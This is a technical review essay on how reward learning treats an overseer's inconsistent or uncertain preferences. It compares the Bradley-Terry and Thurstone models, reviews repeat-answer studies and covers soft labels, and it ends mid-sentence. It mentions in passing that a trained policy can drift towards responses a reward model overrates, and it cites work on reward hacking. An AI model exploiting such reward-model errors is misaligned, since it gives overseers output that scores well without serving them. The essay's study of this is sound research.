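# Modelling an Overseer's Uncertainty About Their Own Preferences in Reward Learning

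## What reward learning assumes about the person giving feedback

Reward learning is a way to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. Developers collect people's judgements of what the system does, fit a function that predicts those judgements, and train the system to score well on that function. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in making chatbots. A person who gives these judgements is called an overseer, and each judgement, whether a choice between two responses or a score, is called a stated preference.

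*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out reward modelling as a general research programme and states its assumption that a system can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". The paper covers only one system and one user, and leaves aside whose preferences should count. Even with one user, the assumption requires that the user has definite intentions, which is doubtful when people are unsure what they prefer.

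Suppose an overseer compares two chatbot replies to someone who has asked whether their short story is ready to send to a magazine. Reply A bluntly says no and lists the story's faults. Reply B is warmer, mentions only the worst fault and encourages another draft. She picks A on Monday, but when she sees the same two replies again on Thursday, she picks B.

The Thursday choice may have been a slip. Perhaps she was tired, skimmed A and clicked the reply on the left, even though her values favoured A all along. This would be an *elicitation error*, a gap between her answer and what her values imply, caused by how the question was asked or answered. More time or a clearer screen would reduce this error.

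Or perhaps she read both replies carefully on both days, but she values both candour and kindness, has never settled how to weigh one against the other, and happened to give candour more weight on Monday. This is *value spread*, variation within one person's own values. Asking her a hundred more times would measure the spread more precisely but would not reduce it.

*Learner's uncertainty* belongs to the system in training. Two conflicting clicks are too little data for it to determine whether the overseer slipped or is torn, or even which reply she picks more often. More data reduces this uncertainty. It can also differ completely from the overseer's own doubt. After a thousand repeats that split evenly, a learner could be nearly certain that she is torn. It could also be very uncertain about someone with a firm preference, if nobody has asked that person yet.

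Disagreement between people is different from inconsistency within one person. If one colleague always picks A and another always picks B, neither is inconsistent, but their pooled answers look just like those of one person who sometimes picks A and sometimes B. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) handles such disagreement by giving each type of person a separate reward function. Disagreement and inconsistency can be measured separately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports one statistic for agreement across annotators and another for how far a single annotator's rating moved when the same pair came back after a delay with the order reversed. On average, the rating moved by a third of a point or less on a five-point scale. People also sometimes reverse their choices outright. In choices between hypothetical kidney patients,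 Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found reversals in roughly 6 to 20% of repeats, and the ten-session study *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) also found instability.

The vocabulary of machine learning does not keep all this separate. Researchers usually split uncertainty into *epistemic*, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric*, the randomness that remains however much the model learns. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for putting error bars on learned rewards, gives the standard decomposition for a label Y, an input X and model parameters θ:

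Var[Y | X] = Var_θ( E[Y | X, θ] ) + E_θ( Var[Y | X, θ] )

The left-hand term of the sum is epistemic and the right-hand term is aleatoric. A learner might give even odds to two hypotheses, that the overseer picks A 90% of the time or that she picks it 10% of the time. Its forecast is then 50%, with a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. A learner that knows she picks A exactly half the time makes the same forecast with the same total variance, but all of it is aleatoric. The split therefore isolates the learner's uncertainty well enough, but the aleatoric term combines mistakes the overseer makes when tired with her being torn between the options. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines even more. It computes "preference uncertainty" from the variability of several annotations of the same action, so the same five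 answers give the same figure whether they came from one person or from five.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the standard pipeline for language models. Developers begin with a model that they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Overseers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. From the comparisons developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy π, meaning the chatbot's probabilities of giving each response, so as to maximize

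average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref (typically the fine-tuned model), and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because r is imperfect, and without it the policy can drift towards responses that r scores too highly.

The overseer plays no part in that last step, so training can use only what the reward model retains about her doubts. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number for each response.

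An overseer's doubt can also be lost earlier in the pipeline. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known early version in which overseers watched pairs of short video clips and could choose one, mark the two as equally good, or mark them as incomparable. The fitting procedure counted an "equal" answer as half a vote for each clip and dropped the "incomparable" answers.

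### Two formulas for a wavering choice

To get from choices to numbers, developers need a rule that ties the two together. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The model gives the probability that the overseer picks response a over response b as P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a and r_b are the rewards of the two responses. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the overseer picks a 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if a's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, since the formula uses only the difference between rewards.

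The other rule is older. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, started from the observation that one person comparing the same two handwriting specimens on successive occasions gives different verdicts. Thurstone concluded that the felt excellence of a specimen fluctuates, and modelled the fluctuation directly. In modern notation:

P(a over b) = Φ( (r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

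Now r_a and r_b are the average felt values of a and b, and s_a and s_b are the standard deviations of those felt values from one asking to the next. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Each time the overseer is asked, her feelings about a and b are fresh draws around r_a and r_b, and she chooses the specimen with the higher draw. Thurstone's complete law also had a term for correlation between the draws, because a generous mood can raise both at once and a strong contrast between the specimens can push them apart. The formula above sets that correlation to zero.

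*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) describes both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone rules by treating the value an overseer feels a response has as its reward plus noise. Under Bradley-Terry, the noise has the same fixed size for every response, so a 60–40 split can only mean that the rewards are close, with a gap of about 0.4. Under Thurstone's rule, the same split might mean a gap of 0.36 if the noise in both responses has a standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 1.8 if it has a standard deviation of 5. In the second case, one response is much better on average, but the overseer has very mixed feelings about both.

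Neither formula identifies the source of the fluctuation. The basic form of Thurstone's law covers one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone treated extending it to a group in which each member judges once as an extra assumption, safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way". A companion paper, *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, also distinguishes the spread of felt values from ordinary error of observation, because the spread belongs to a single stimulus while an observational error combines the effects of two. This distinction is close to the one between value spread and elicitation error, but not the same. A passing bad mood that makes one specimen look worse would count towards Thurstone's spread, though few people would call it part of the judge's values.

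Users of the Bradley-Terry model have been less explicit about their assumptions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reconstructed what the usual interpretation requires. Each response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then answers deterministically. The randomness comes from which annotator is asked, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between biases have a logistic distribution. This interpretation rules out the overseer who answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday, because each annotator always gives the same answer. Sun and colleagues add that the formula also follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random, which would allow for her. The same equation can therefore describe either a group of people with firm views or one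 person who wavers, and a developer can fit it without deciding which of them supplied the data.

The 2017 video-clip work modelled one source of error separately, by assuming a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random. The probability of choosing clip a over clip b is then 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r_a − r_b), which never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. The 10% chance is the same for easy and hard pairs.

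### What a point estimate does with one or two answers

Reward learning usually fits the reward function by maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. This gives a point estimate, a single best-fitting reward function with no measure of how far off it could be. The method's behaviour on very little data is easy to work out by hand.

The gap between the two replies about the short story is d = r_A − r_B. After Monday, the only data point is one choice of A, which has likelihood σ(d). This likelihood is 0.73 at d = 1 and 0.993 at d = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as d grows. The best fit to that one choice is therefore an infinite gap, which means unlimited confidence that A is better. Allowing for random answers does not prevent this, because 0.05 + 0.9 σ(d) also keeps rising.

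After Thursday the data are one choice each way, and the likelihood is σ(d) · σ(−d), which now peaks, at 0.25 when d = 0. One answer has moved the fitted gap from infinity to zero. The fit also returns zero for a thousand answers that split 500–500, or for a pair that the overseer explicitly marked as equal, even though these are very different states of knowledge. If she would pick A nine times in ten, two answers would still split 18% of the time, against 50% if she were exactly indifferent. Two answers therefore hardly distinguish those cases, while a thousand evenly split answers rule out a nine-in-ten preference for A beyond serious doubt.

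*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) follows the problem through to the trained policy. Its example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times but compares options 1 and 3 only once. Option 1 loses that single comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fitted reward of option 3 becomes infinitely higher than that of option 1, and a policy that maximizes fitted reward chooses option 3, whose true reward is 0. A KL penalty cannot prevent this. If the reference policy gives option 3 a probability of p, the penalty for always choosing it is a multiple of log(1/p), which is finite, while the gain in fitted reward is infinite.

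In practice, reward models produce finite values. They share parameters across millions of possible responses, so evidence about one pair also affects the rewards for similar pairs, and developers stop training early or add a penalty on large values. But when a pair has little data, the fitted gap depends more on the penalty than on the overseer. After Monday's single answer, a penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap gives a fitted gap of about 1.6, while a penalty one-tenth as large gives a gap of 3.4, even though nothing about the overseer has changed.

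Zhu and colleagues also restate the method's classical guarantee. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the mix of comparisons stays fixed, the point estimate converges to the true rewards as the number of answers grows without limit. Reward modelling in practice is far from that limit. Sun and colleagues contrast it with the public "arenas" that rank chatbots by the same formula, where one study had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Reward modelling typically has about half as many comparisons as responses, so each response is compared only once.

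### Three accounts of the overseer

Leaving the fitting method aside, there are three broad proposals for what a stated preference is evidence of.

One account treats it as a noisy report of a fact and summarizes the evidence with a *point estimate*. The overseer has a definite value for each reply, her answers track the difference between those values, and any departure from it is error. On this account she did prefer A or B by some amount, or was exactly indifferent, on both days, and the reversal is noise to average out. Its defenders can point out that picking out good responses may not require much more. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly to do this, without exact reward values. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* disputes the underlying picture. It holds that people have no single unchanging set of values to learn, because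 the value someone acts on shifts with the occasion. Leaving a party early is usually fine, for example, but not when the party is for your sister before her wedding. A reward function can accommodate this example, because it takes the situation as an input and can give different scores to leaving different parties. A reversal with the situation held fixed, like the one on Thursday, is harder for the account to explain.

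Another proposal replaces the single number with a *probability distribution over utilities*. In the usual Bayesian version, the overseer has one true utility function, and the probabilities express the learner's uncertainty about it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reward this way, as a hidden quantity whose distribution depends on the preference data, the person or institution, and the setting. It adds that maximizing the average is not enough when the variance is large. Gaussian processes, which put a distribution over whole functions, also belong to this family. In Thurstone's version, the distribution describes the overseer herself, who values A at different levels on different days, with stable frequencies. *RewardUQ* compares the two versions and assumes a fixed reward with all the randomness in the labels, but notes that some earlier work puts Gaussian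 noise into the reward itself. Both versions require a number for how probable, or how frequent, each candidate utility is.

The third proposal is to keep a *set of utilities* without assigning probabilities within it. Each stated preference is partial information that rules out some of the functions. This assumes that the overseer's values may be incomplete. She may have no preference between A and B without regarding them as equally good, because her values don't determine how much candour to trade for kindness. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* makes the related argument that utility functions in general run into difficulty when someone pursues several independent objectives and cannot reduce them to one another. A strict version of the proposal has trouble with the Monday and Thursday answers, since A over B rules out every function that doesn't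 rank A higher, B over A rules out every function that does, and none remain. The proposal therefore needs either some allowance for error or a rule that treats a reversal as a sign of incomparability, as well as a rule for acting when the remaining functions disagree. *RewardUQ* attaches upper and lower bounds to each reward, but these form a confidence interval around one true value, not a set of utilities in this sense.

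### What would count as evidence

A reversal rate alone does little to distinguish the three accounts, because all of them are compatible with one. The evidence has to come from how the reversals change when something else changes.

An experimenter can help distinguish elicitation error from value spread by changing how the questions are asked. If reversals fade when people have more time, a rest beforehand and a balanced screen layout, they were mostly elicitation error. If they persist and depend on which considerations have been brought to mind, value spread is the better explanation. For example, she might pick the kinder reply after reading about a writer who gave up, and the blunter one after reading about a writer who wasted years. Even so, choices may be hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions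 went on. That could be fatigue, in which case a developer should trust the early answers, or it could be people working out what they think, in which case the later ones are better. They concluded that choices alone did not show which explanation was right, and called for data on people's reasons.

The assumption of a fixed reward with uniform noise can also be tested. Under Bradley-Terry, if one person picks a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, she must pick a over c 88% of the time. Under Thurstone's rule, the last figure depends on how much her feelings about each option vary. If the standard deviation for b is three times that for a and c, the same two 73% figures imply that she picks a over c more than 99% of the time. The test requires the same person to compare the same pairs many times, and training datasets almost never contain such repeats.

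A researcher can test for incomparability by taking two replies, A and B, between which the overseer says she has no preference, and slightly improving one, for example by fixing a typo in B. If A and B had been exactly equal in value to her, she should now prefer the corrected B. If she still has no preference, they were not equal. The test only works where people can decline to choose, which rules out a forced choice between two buttons. Someone with wide value spread would also shift only slightly after so small a change, so the strongest evidence for the set account comes from people who keep declining when the stakes are real and they have had time to think.

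Trained systems provide another kind of evidence. Researchers can build an assistant on each account of the overseer and compare how often the assistants go wrong, or prove what each would do under stated conditions. These results help show which mistake about the overseer does the least harm, but an assistant built on a false account of her might still perform best.

There may be part of the disagreement that no experiment can settle. The forum essay *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that researchers should stop asking how well a learning procedure converges on the true reward, which nobody has satisfactorily defined, and instead ask whether the procedure is a good definition of human values. Someone who accepts this can still count reversals, but can't call one an error without first saying which procedure would have produced the right answer.

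## Studies that ask people the same question more than once

Political scientists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about why people change their answers to survey questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply that argument to the data used to train chatbots. They begin with Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report. Researchers call an answer given without an opinion a *non-attitude*. People give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

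The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a different explanation in 1995. He argued that people do have preferences, but build them when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people sometimes choose one option and then score the rejected option higher, or change their minds when "90% survival" is reworded as "10% mortality". Ghafouri and colleagues call a preference built this way a *constructed preference*.

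Two simpler explanations are random error, where someone compares the options properly but gets a slightly different result each time, and inattention, where they barely read the options. Both are elicitation error. A constructed preference is value spread if the overseer's own competing concerns decide the answer, and elicitation error if the wording or screen layout does. A non-attitude is neither, because there are no values for the answer to misreport.

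### Twenty answers about the same two patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two kidney-allocation experiments that repeated their questions far more often than most studies do. The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants read 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, so anyone who finished Study Two judged each one twenty times. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and shuffled the order of the patients' features to make the repeats harder to spot. Many people dropped out, and the results cover the 19 participants in Study One and 52 in Study Two who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

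The researchers meant three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited seven years, and would be able to work 20 more hours a week. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient.

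Stability here means the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would average about 59%. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. In Study One, it was about 99% on the easy pairs and 90% to 95% on the others, though only one of the other pairs really divided people.

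The easy pairs limit how many of the reversals could be careless clicks. Someone who answered at random a fixed fraction of the time would do so on easy and hard pairs alike, and the answers on the easy pairs put that fraction at about 2% at most. (The 2017 video-clip work assumed 10%.) In Study Two a pop-up also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs. Haste doesn't explain the reversals either. On the controversial pairs, participants spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The number of features to compare alone doesn't explain the reversals, since one easy pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and its stability was 99%.

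The best predictor of wavering was how close the two patients were on the participant's own priorities. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to give every patient a priority score. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). The fit included answers to the repeated pairs, so part of this link may be circular. Keswani and colleagues avoided that problem in their larger follow-up by fitting the scores only to pairs that did not repeat, and they still found less stability on close pairs.

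This result is hard to explain by non-attitudes, because if people had no views, their answers to other questions should not predict where they waver. It helps much less in choosing among the remaining explanations, because random error around fixed values would mostly flip answers on close pairs, and so would a small day-to-day change in how much someone cares about dependents or waiting time. The researchers add that some participants may have been indifferent between patients with similar scores.

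Participants also differed widely in consistency, which the averages don't show. If everyone had made their usual choice with 86% probability each time, only about one in twenty of those who answered all twenty times would have been perfectly consistent. In fact, 15 to 23 participants were, depending on the pair. Another 20 to 25 had a stability between 80% and just under 100%, and only eight or nine were below 70%, where most people answering at random would be. So participants neither all wavered equally nor divided neatly into people with firm views and people with none.

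The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person gave the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people did so for 73% to 75%. The gap is small, but the comparison isn't fair, because the models of different people were each fitted to all of a person's sessions, while the same-person models were each fitted to only the 60 answers from one session.

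A better baseline in the paper is an imaginary participant who applies a fixed list of rules without error. Models fitted to that participant's separate sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs, and agreement for real participants was seven to nine percentage points lower. Most of the disagreement between a real participant's models therefore comes from having so few answers per session. The paper treats the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But random errors in applying an unchanged rule would also make the fitted models disagree, and the imaginary participant made no errors.

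A decline in agreement as sessions get further apart is better evidence of change, because constant random error would not produce it. Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found such a decline, though a weak one (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time). They also identified 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. For this group, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting answers as more questions went by. A neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

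### A three-day retest of chatbot replies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest in which people judged chatbot replies, which is closer to the usual task than choosing between kidney patients. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten people returned and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) in which they had first called a reply "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) in which they had called it "slightly better".

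A repeat rate of 68% does not mean that people pick their favoured reply 68% of the time. Suppose that for every pair a person has the same probability p of picking the favoured reply, independently each time. Two answers match if both go to the favoured reply or both go to the other one, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. In Bradley-Terry terms, that is a reward gap of about 1.4. The same sum gives p = 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better".

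The assumption that p is the same for every pair matters, because other patterns of preference can give the same repeat rate. People who had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64% would also repeat 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of their choices. Asking a third time wouldn't separate the two possibilities. Three answers to a two-way question either all match or split two to one, and the repeat rate determines how often each happens, so both possibilities predict three matching answers for 52% of pairs. The predictions differ only once people are asked a fourth time. An even two–two split should then occur for 15% of pairs if p is always 0.8, but for 24% if people toss a coin on 64% of pairs.

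To judge a reward model, a developer needs to know which version is closer to the truth. If p is always 0.8, a perfect model of these people would predict 80% of their individual answers. If they choose at random on 64% of pairs, no model could predict more than 68%. For the "much better" pairs, the same reasoning gives a maximum somewhere between 74% and 85%. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of choices on pairs of this kind, so its room for improvement might be anywhere from about 1 to about 12 percentage points.

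All of these figures are rough. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, which is unlikely with only ten people, p could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.87, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer seems to count as a failure to repeat, although it is milder than a reversal. Because the figure for "slightly better" was low, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Those judgements are more repeatable, but using them alone leaves out the cases in which people were least sure.

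Answers can also conflict when no time has passed. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people to talk to four chatbots side by side, then rank them and separately score each one from 0 to 100. The chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. The mismatches in the other trials resemble those between choices and scores that led to Slovic's view, though random error in judging closely matched chatbots would also produce some of them.

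The same people's general wishes looked steadier. In 2023 they had written down how they wanted AI to behave, and when they saw their statements two years later, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with your own words is an easy test, and 47% of participants edited the text when given the chance, mostly making small changes.

Judgements that aren't about preference may be steadier still. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* collected repeated ratings of how similar two responses are, and none changed by more than one point. One point is still a quarter of the five-point scale's range, though, and more than enough to count as inconsistent in the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues.

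### Searching existing datasets for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two published datasets instead of running their own retest, looking for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100, with the number hidden. In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. PluriHarms contains no replies, so its ratings are further than PRISM's from the preferences usually used to train a reward model.

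Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts by similarity of meaning and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. These are not rates of self-contradiction, because the pairs were matched by prompt and PRISM participants usually saw several different replies to the same prompt, which even someone with completely firm views might score differently. When they also required the replies to be identical, the 136 PRISM pairs fell to 65, and when they required the same chatbot as well, 44 remained.

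In one of those 44 cases, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another, a person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand, by type of content, quality of the reply, pattern of scores, whether different criteria supported different scores, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

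| Category | Cases | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Very different scores for a routine greeting |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A reply that could seem either balanced or evasive |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A middling or high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

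The sorting depends heavily on what the researchers thought people could have views about. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the non-attitude category because they thought greetings give people nothing to have a preference about. The scores alone could equally come from someone who was bored or careless with the slider. The 44 cases include only ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how common such changes are, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

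Some of these cases may also not be changes over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two replies from the same chatbot side by side. When the prompt was a simple "thank you", the two replies could easily have been identical. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but some of the 44 may be identical replies on a single screen, which a participant might have scored differently because they thought they were meant to pick a winner.

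### Wording, leniency and the averages

PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so there Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording. They picked three pairs of requests they judged equivalent. One pair asked, in slightly different technical language, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator rated the two requests 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. In four other pairs, one request was clearly worse by the researchers' criteria, and annotators put the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons.

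Between two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average rating differed by only about one point, so the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor requests, 24% changed their rating by that much and the average differed by 15 points, so annotators tended to move in the same direction. Averaging over more people would remove the changes that cancel out, but not the shared shift. The wording alone might have caused that shift, or annotators might have seen a real difference, since only one version mentioned increasing reactivity "rapidly". Because nobody rated the same wording twice, the test can't show how many of the large changes would have happened without a change in wording.

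Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators rated requests as less harmful. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. Across annotators, this ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower.

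The less consistent annotators' lower ratings count against *symmetric noise*, the assumption that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Under that assumption, if all annotators held the same views and differed only in consistency, their errors would cancel out over many ratings and their averages would match. A reward model fitted on that assumption would not correct for the lower ratings, and would learn a more lenient standard than the steadier annotators apply.

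But the correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone becomes more lenient by becoming less consistent, or that the lenient ratings are the mistaken ones. The measure also uses different requests within a theme, not repeats of one request, so it can count finer distinctions as inconsistency. An annotator who considers some privacy questions harmless and others serious will have a higher variance and a lower average than one who rates them all as serious. The ends of the scale can also bias the averages. Someone whose real view is 90, and who wavers by 30 points either way, will record 60 or 100 because the scale stops at 100, and those ratings average 80.

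The paper's most quoted figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of requests. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. The verdict changed for 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. It isn't clear how these counts lead to 18.6%. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

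Dismissing a few bad annotators is unlikely to solve the problem, because consistency varied gradually across annotators, with no separate cluster of unreliable ones. Consistency also depended more on the theme than on the person. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation.

### Designs that would separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter needs to repeat some questions word for word and others in a new wording, with the same people and the same delay. If 10% of answers change when the wording stays the same and 25% change when it varies, the extra 15 percentage points are due to the wording. This separates constructed preferences from random error only where the wording shapes the preference. If candour matters more on some days to the overseer judging the two story replies, her answers will change as often with identical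 wording as with new wording.

Inattention is easier to test. An experimenter can measure how often people answer without reading by mixing obvious questions in with the hard ones, as with the easy kidney pairs, and can also pay people to take care. To test for non-attitudes, the experimenter needs to ask the same question at least four times, to find out whether some people answer it almost at random, and to ask related questions, to see whether their answers are consistent. An "unsure" option would help too, if people use it honestly. Whether a statistician can then separate the sources of the remaining variation depends on further assumptions about how people answer.

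Repeating a question will not reveal a consistent misunderstanding. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both may give perfectly stable answers even though they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, which is slow and expensive.

Asking annotators some questions twice is cheap. One recommendation is to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. This would identify people who answer almost at random, but two answers per item are too few to show whether someone has no view or is torn between two considerations.

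## Studies that let people say how sure they are

Asking an overseer how sure she is takes less time than repeating the same comparison many times to find out whether she is torn. If she picks reply A over reply B, she could add that she is 70% sure, or that A is only slightly better. She could also decline to choose. These answers help a learner only if people have some idea how sure they are and the developer knows what their answers mean.

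A plain choice of A is a *hard label*. A *soft label* divides the probability, with say 70% for A and 30% for B. If z is the share for A and d is the reward gap r_A − r_B, a developer can fit the reward model by minimizing

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

The minimum is at σ(d) = z, so a soft label of 70% gives a gap of 0.85, whereas a single hard choice pushes the gap to infinity.

But 70% can mean several things. The overseer may be certain that she mildly prefers A. She may think A is much better if its criticisms of the story are accurate, and be 70% sure that they are. Or the figure may come from a vote in which 70 of 100 people firmly chose A and 30 firmly chose B. The formula returns 0.85 in all three cases, even though checking the criticisms would remove the doubt in the second and nobody holds the average view in the third.

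*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives an example in which the vote is unanimous but the average confidence is only 51%, because everyone is 51% sure of the same answer. Averaging confidence also loses information, since 100 people who are each 70% sure of A have the same average confidence in A as a group of 70 who are certain of A and 30 who are certain of B. A developer has to keep each person's response to tell those groups apart.

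| Format | What the overseer might say | What developers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "70% A" | Fit a finite reward gap |
| Strength scale | "A is slightly better" | Give the answer less weight, or ask for a smaller gap |
| Tie | "They are equally good" | Pull the two rewards together, or drop the pair |
| Unsure | "I can't tell" | Count it as part of a vote, or drop it |
| Refusal | "Neither will do" or "flip a coin" | Usually drop it |

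### Do people know how sure they are?

With factual questions, researchers can check people's confidence against the correct answers. Someone is *calibrated* if, for example, she is right on 70% of the questions where she says she is 70% sure. Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so the nearest test is whether people answer more consistently on repeated questions when they say they are surer.

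In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) had students rate 200 snacks three times each on a 100-point slider and, after every rating, say how sure they were on a six-step scale. They recruited 37 students and kept 26 for the analysis. Ratings varied less for the snacks people were surer about, but the link was weak (a median rank correlation of −0.245). Three ratings give only a rough measure of variability, which would weaken the correlation. But people tend to be surest about things they rate very high or very low, and ratings near the end of a slider have less room to vary, which could produce some of the correlation by itself.

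Results for choices are mixed. In a second experiment, Lee and Coricelli found that people's choices matched their ratings more often when they were surer of those ratings, and *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know* reports the same. But in *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, certainty about the options predicted how confident people felt in their choice, but not whether it matched their ratings. In the small chatbot retest, "much better" verdicts were somewhat steadier, which is weak evidence for a link.

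So how sure people say they are is probably some guide to how steady their answers are. It doesn't show why the answers are unsteady, because someone who skimmed the replies and someone torn between candour and kindness could both honestly say "not very sure".

### Soft labels for images

The best-controlled evidence that such reports help a learner comes from image labelling. Collins and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as trucks and frogs. Earlier researchers had collected hard labels from about 51 people per image. Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people and collected soft labels from about six per image for 1,000 images, most of which were chosen because people had disagreed about them. Each participant named the most likely category and gave its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any categories that the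 image definitely did not show.

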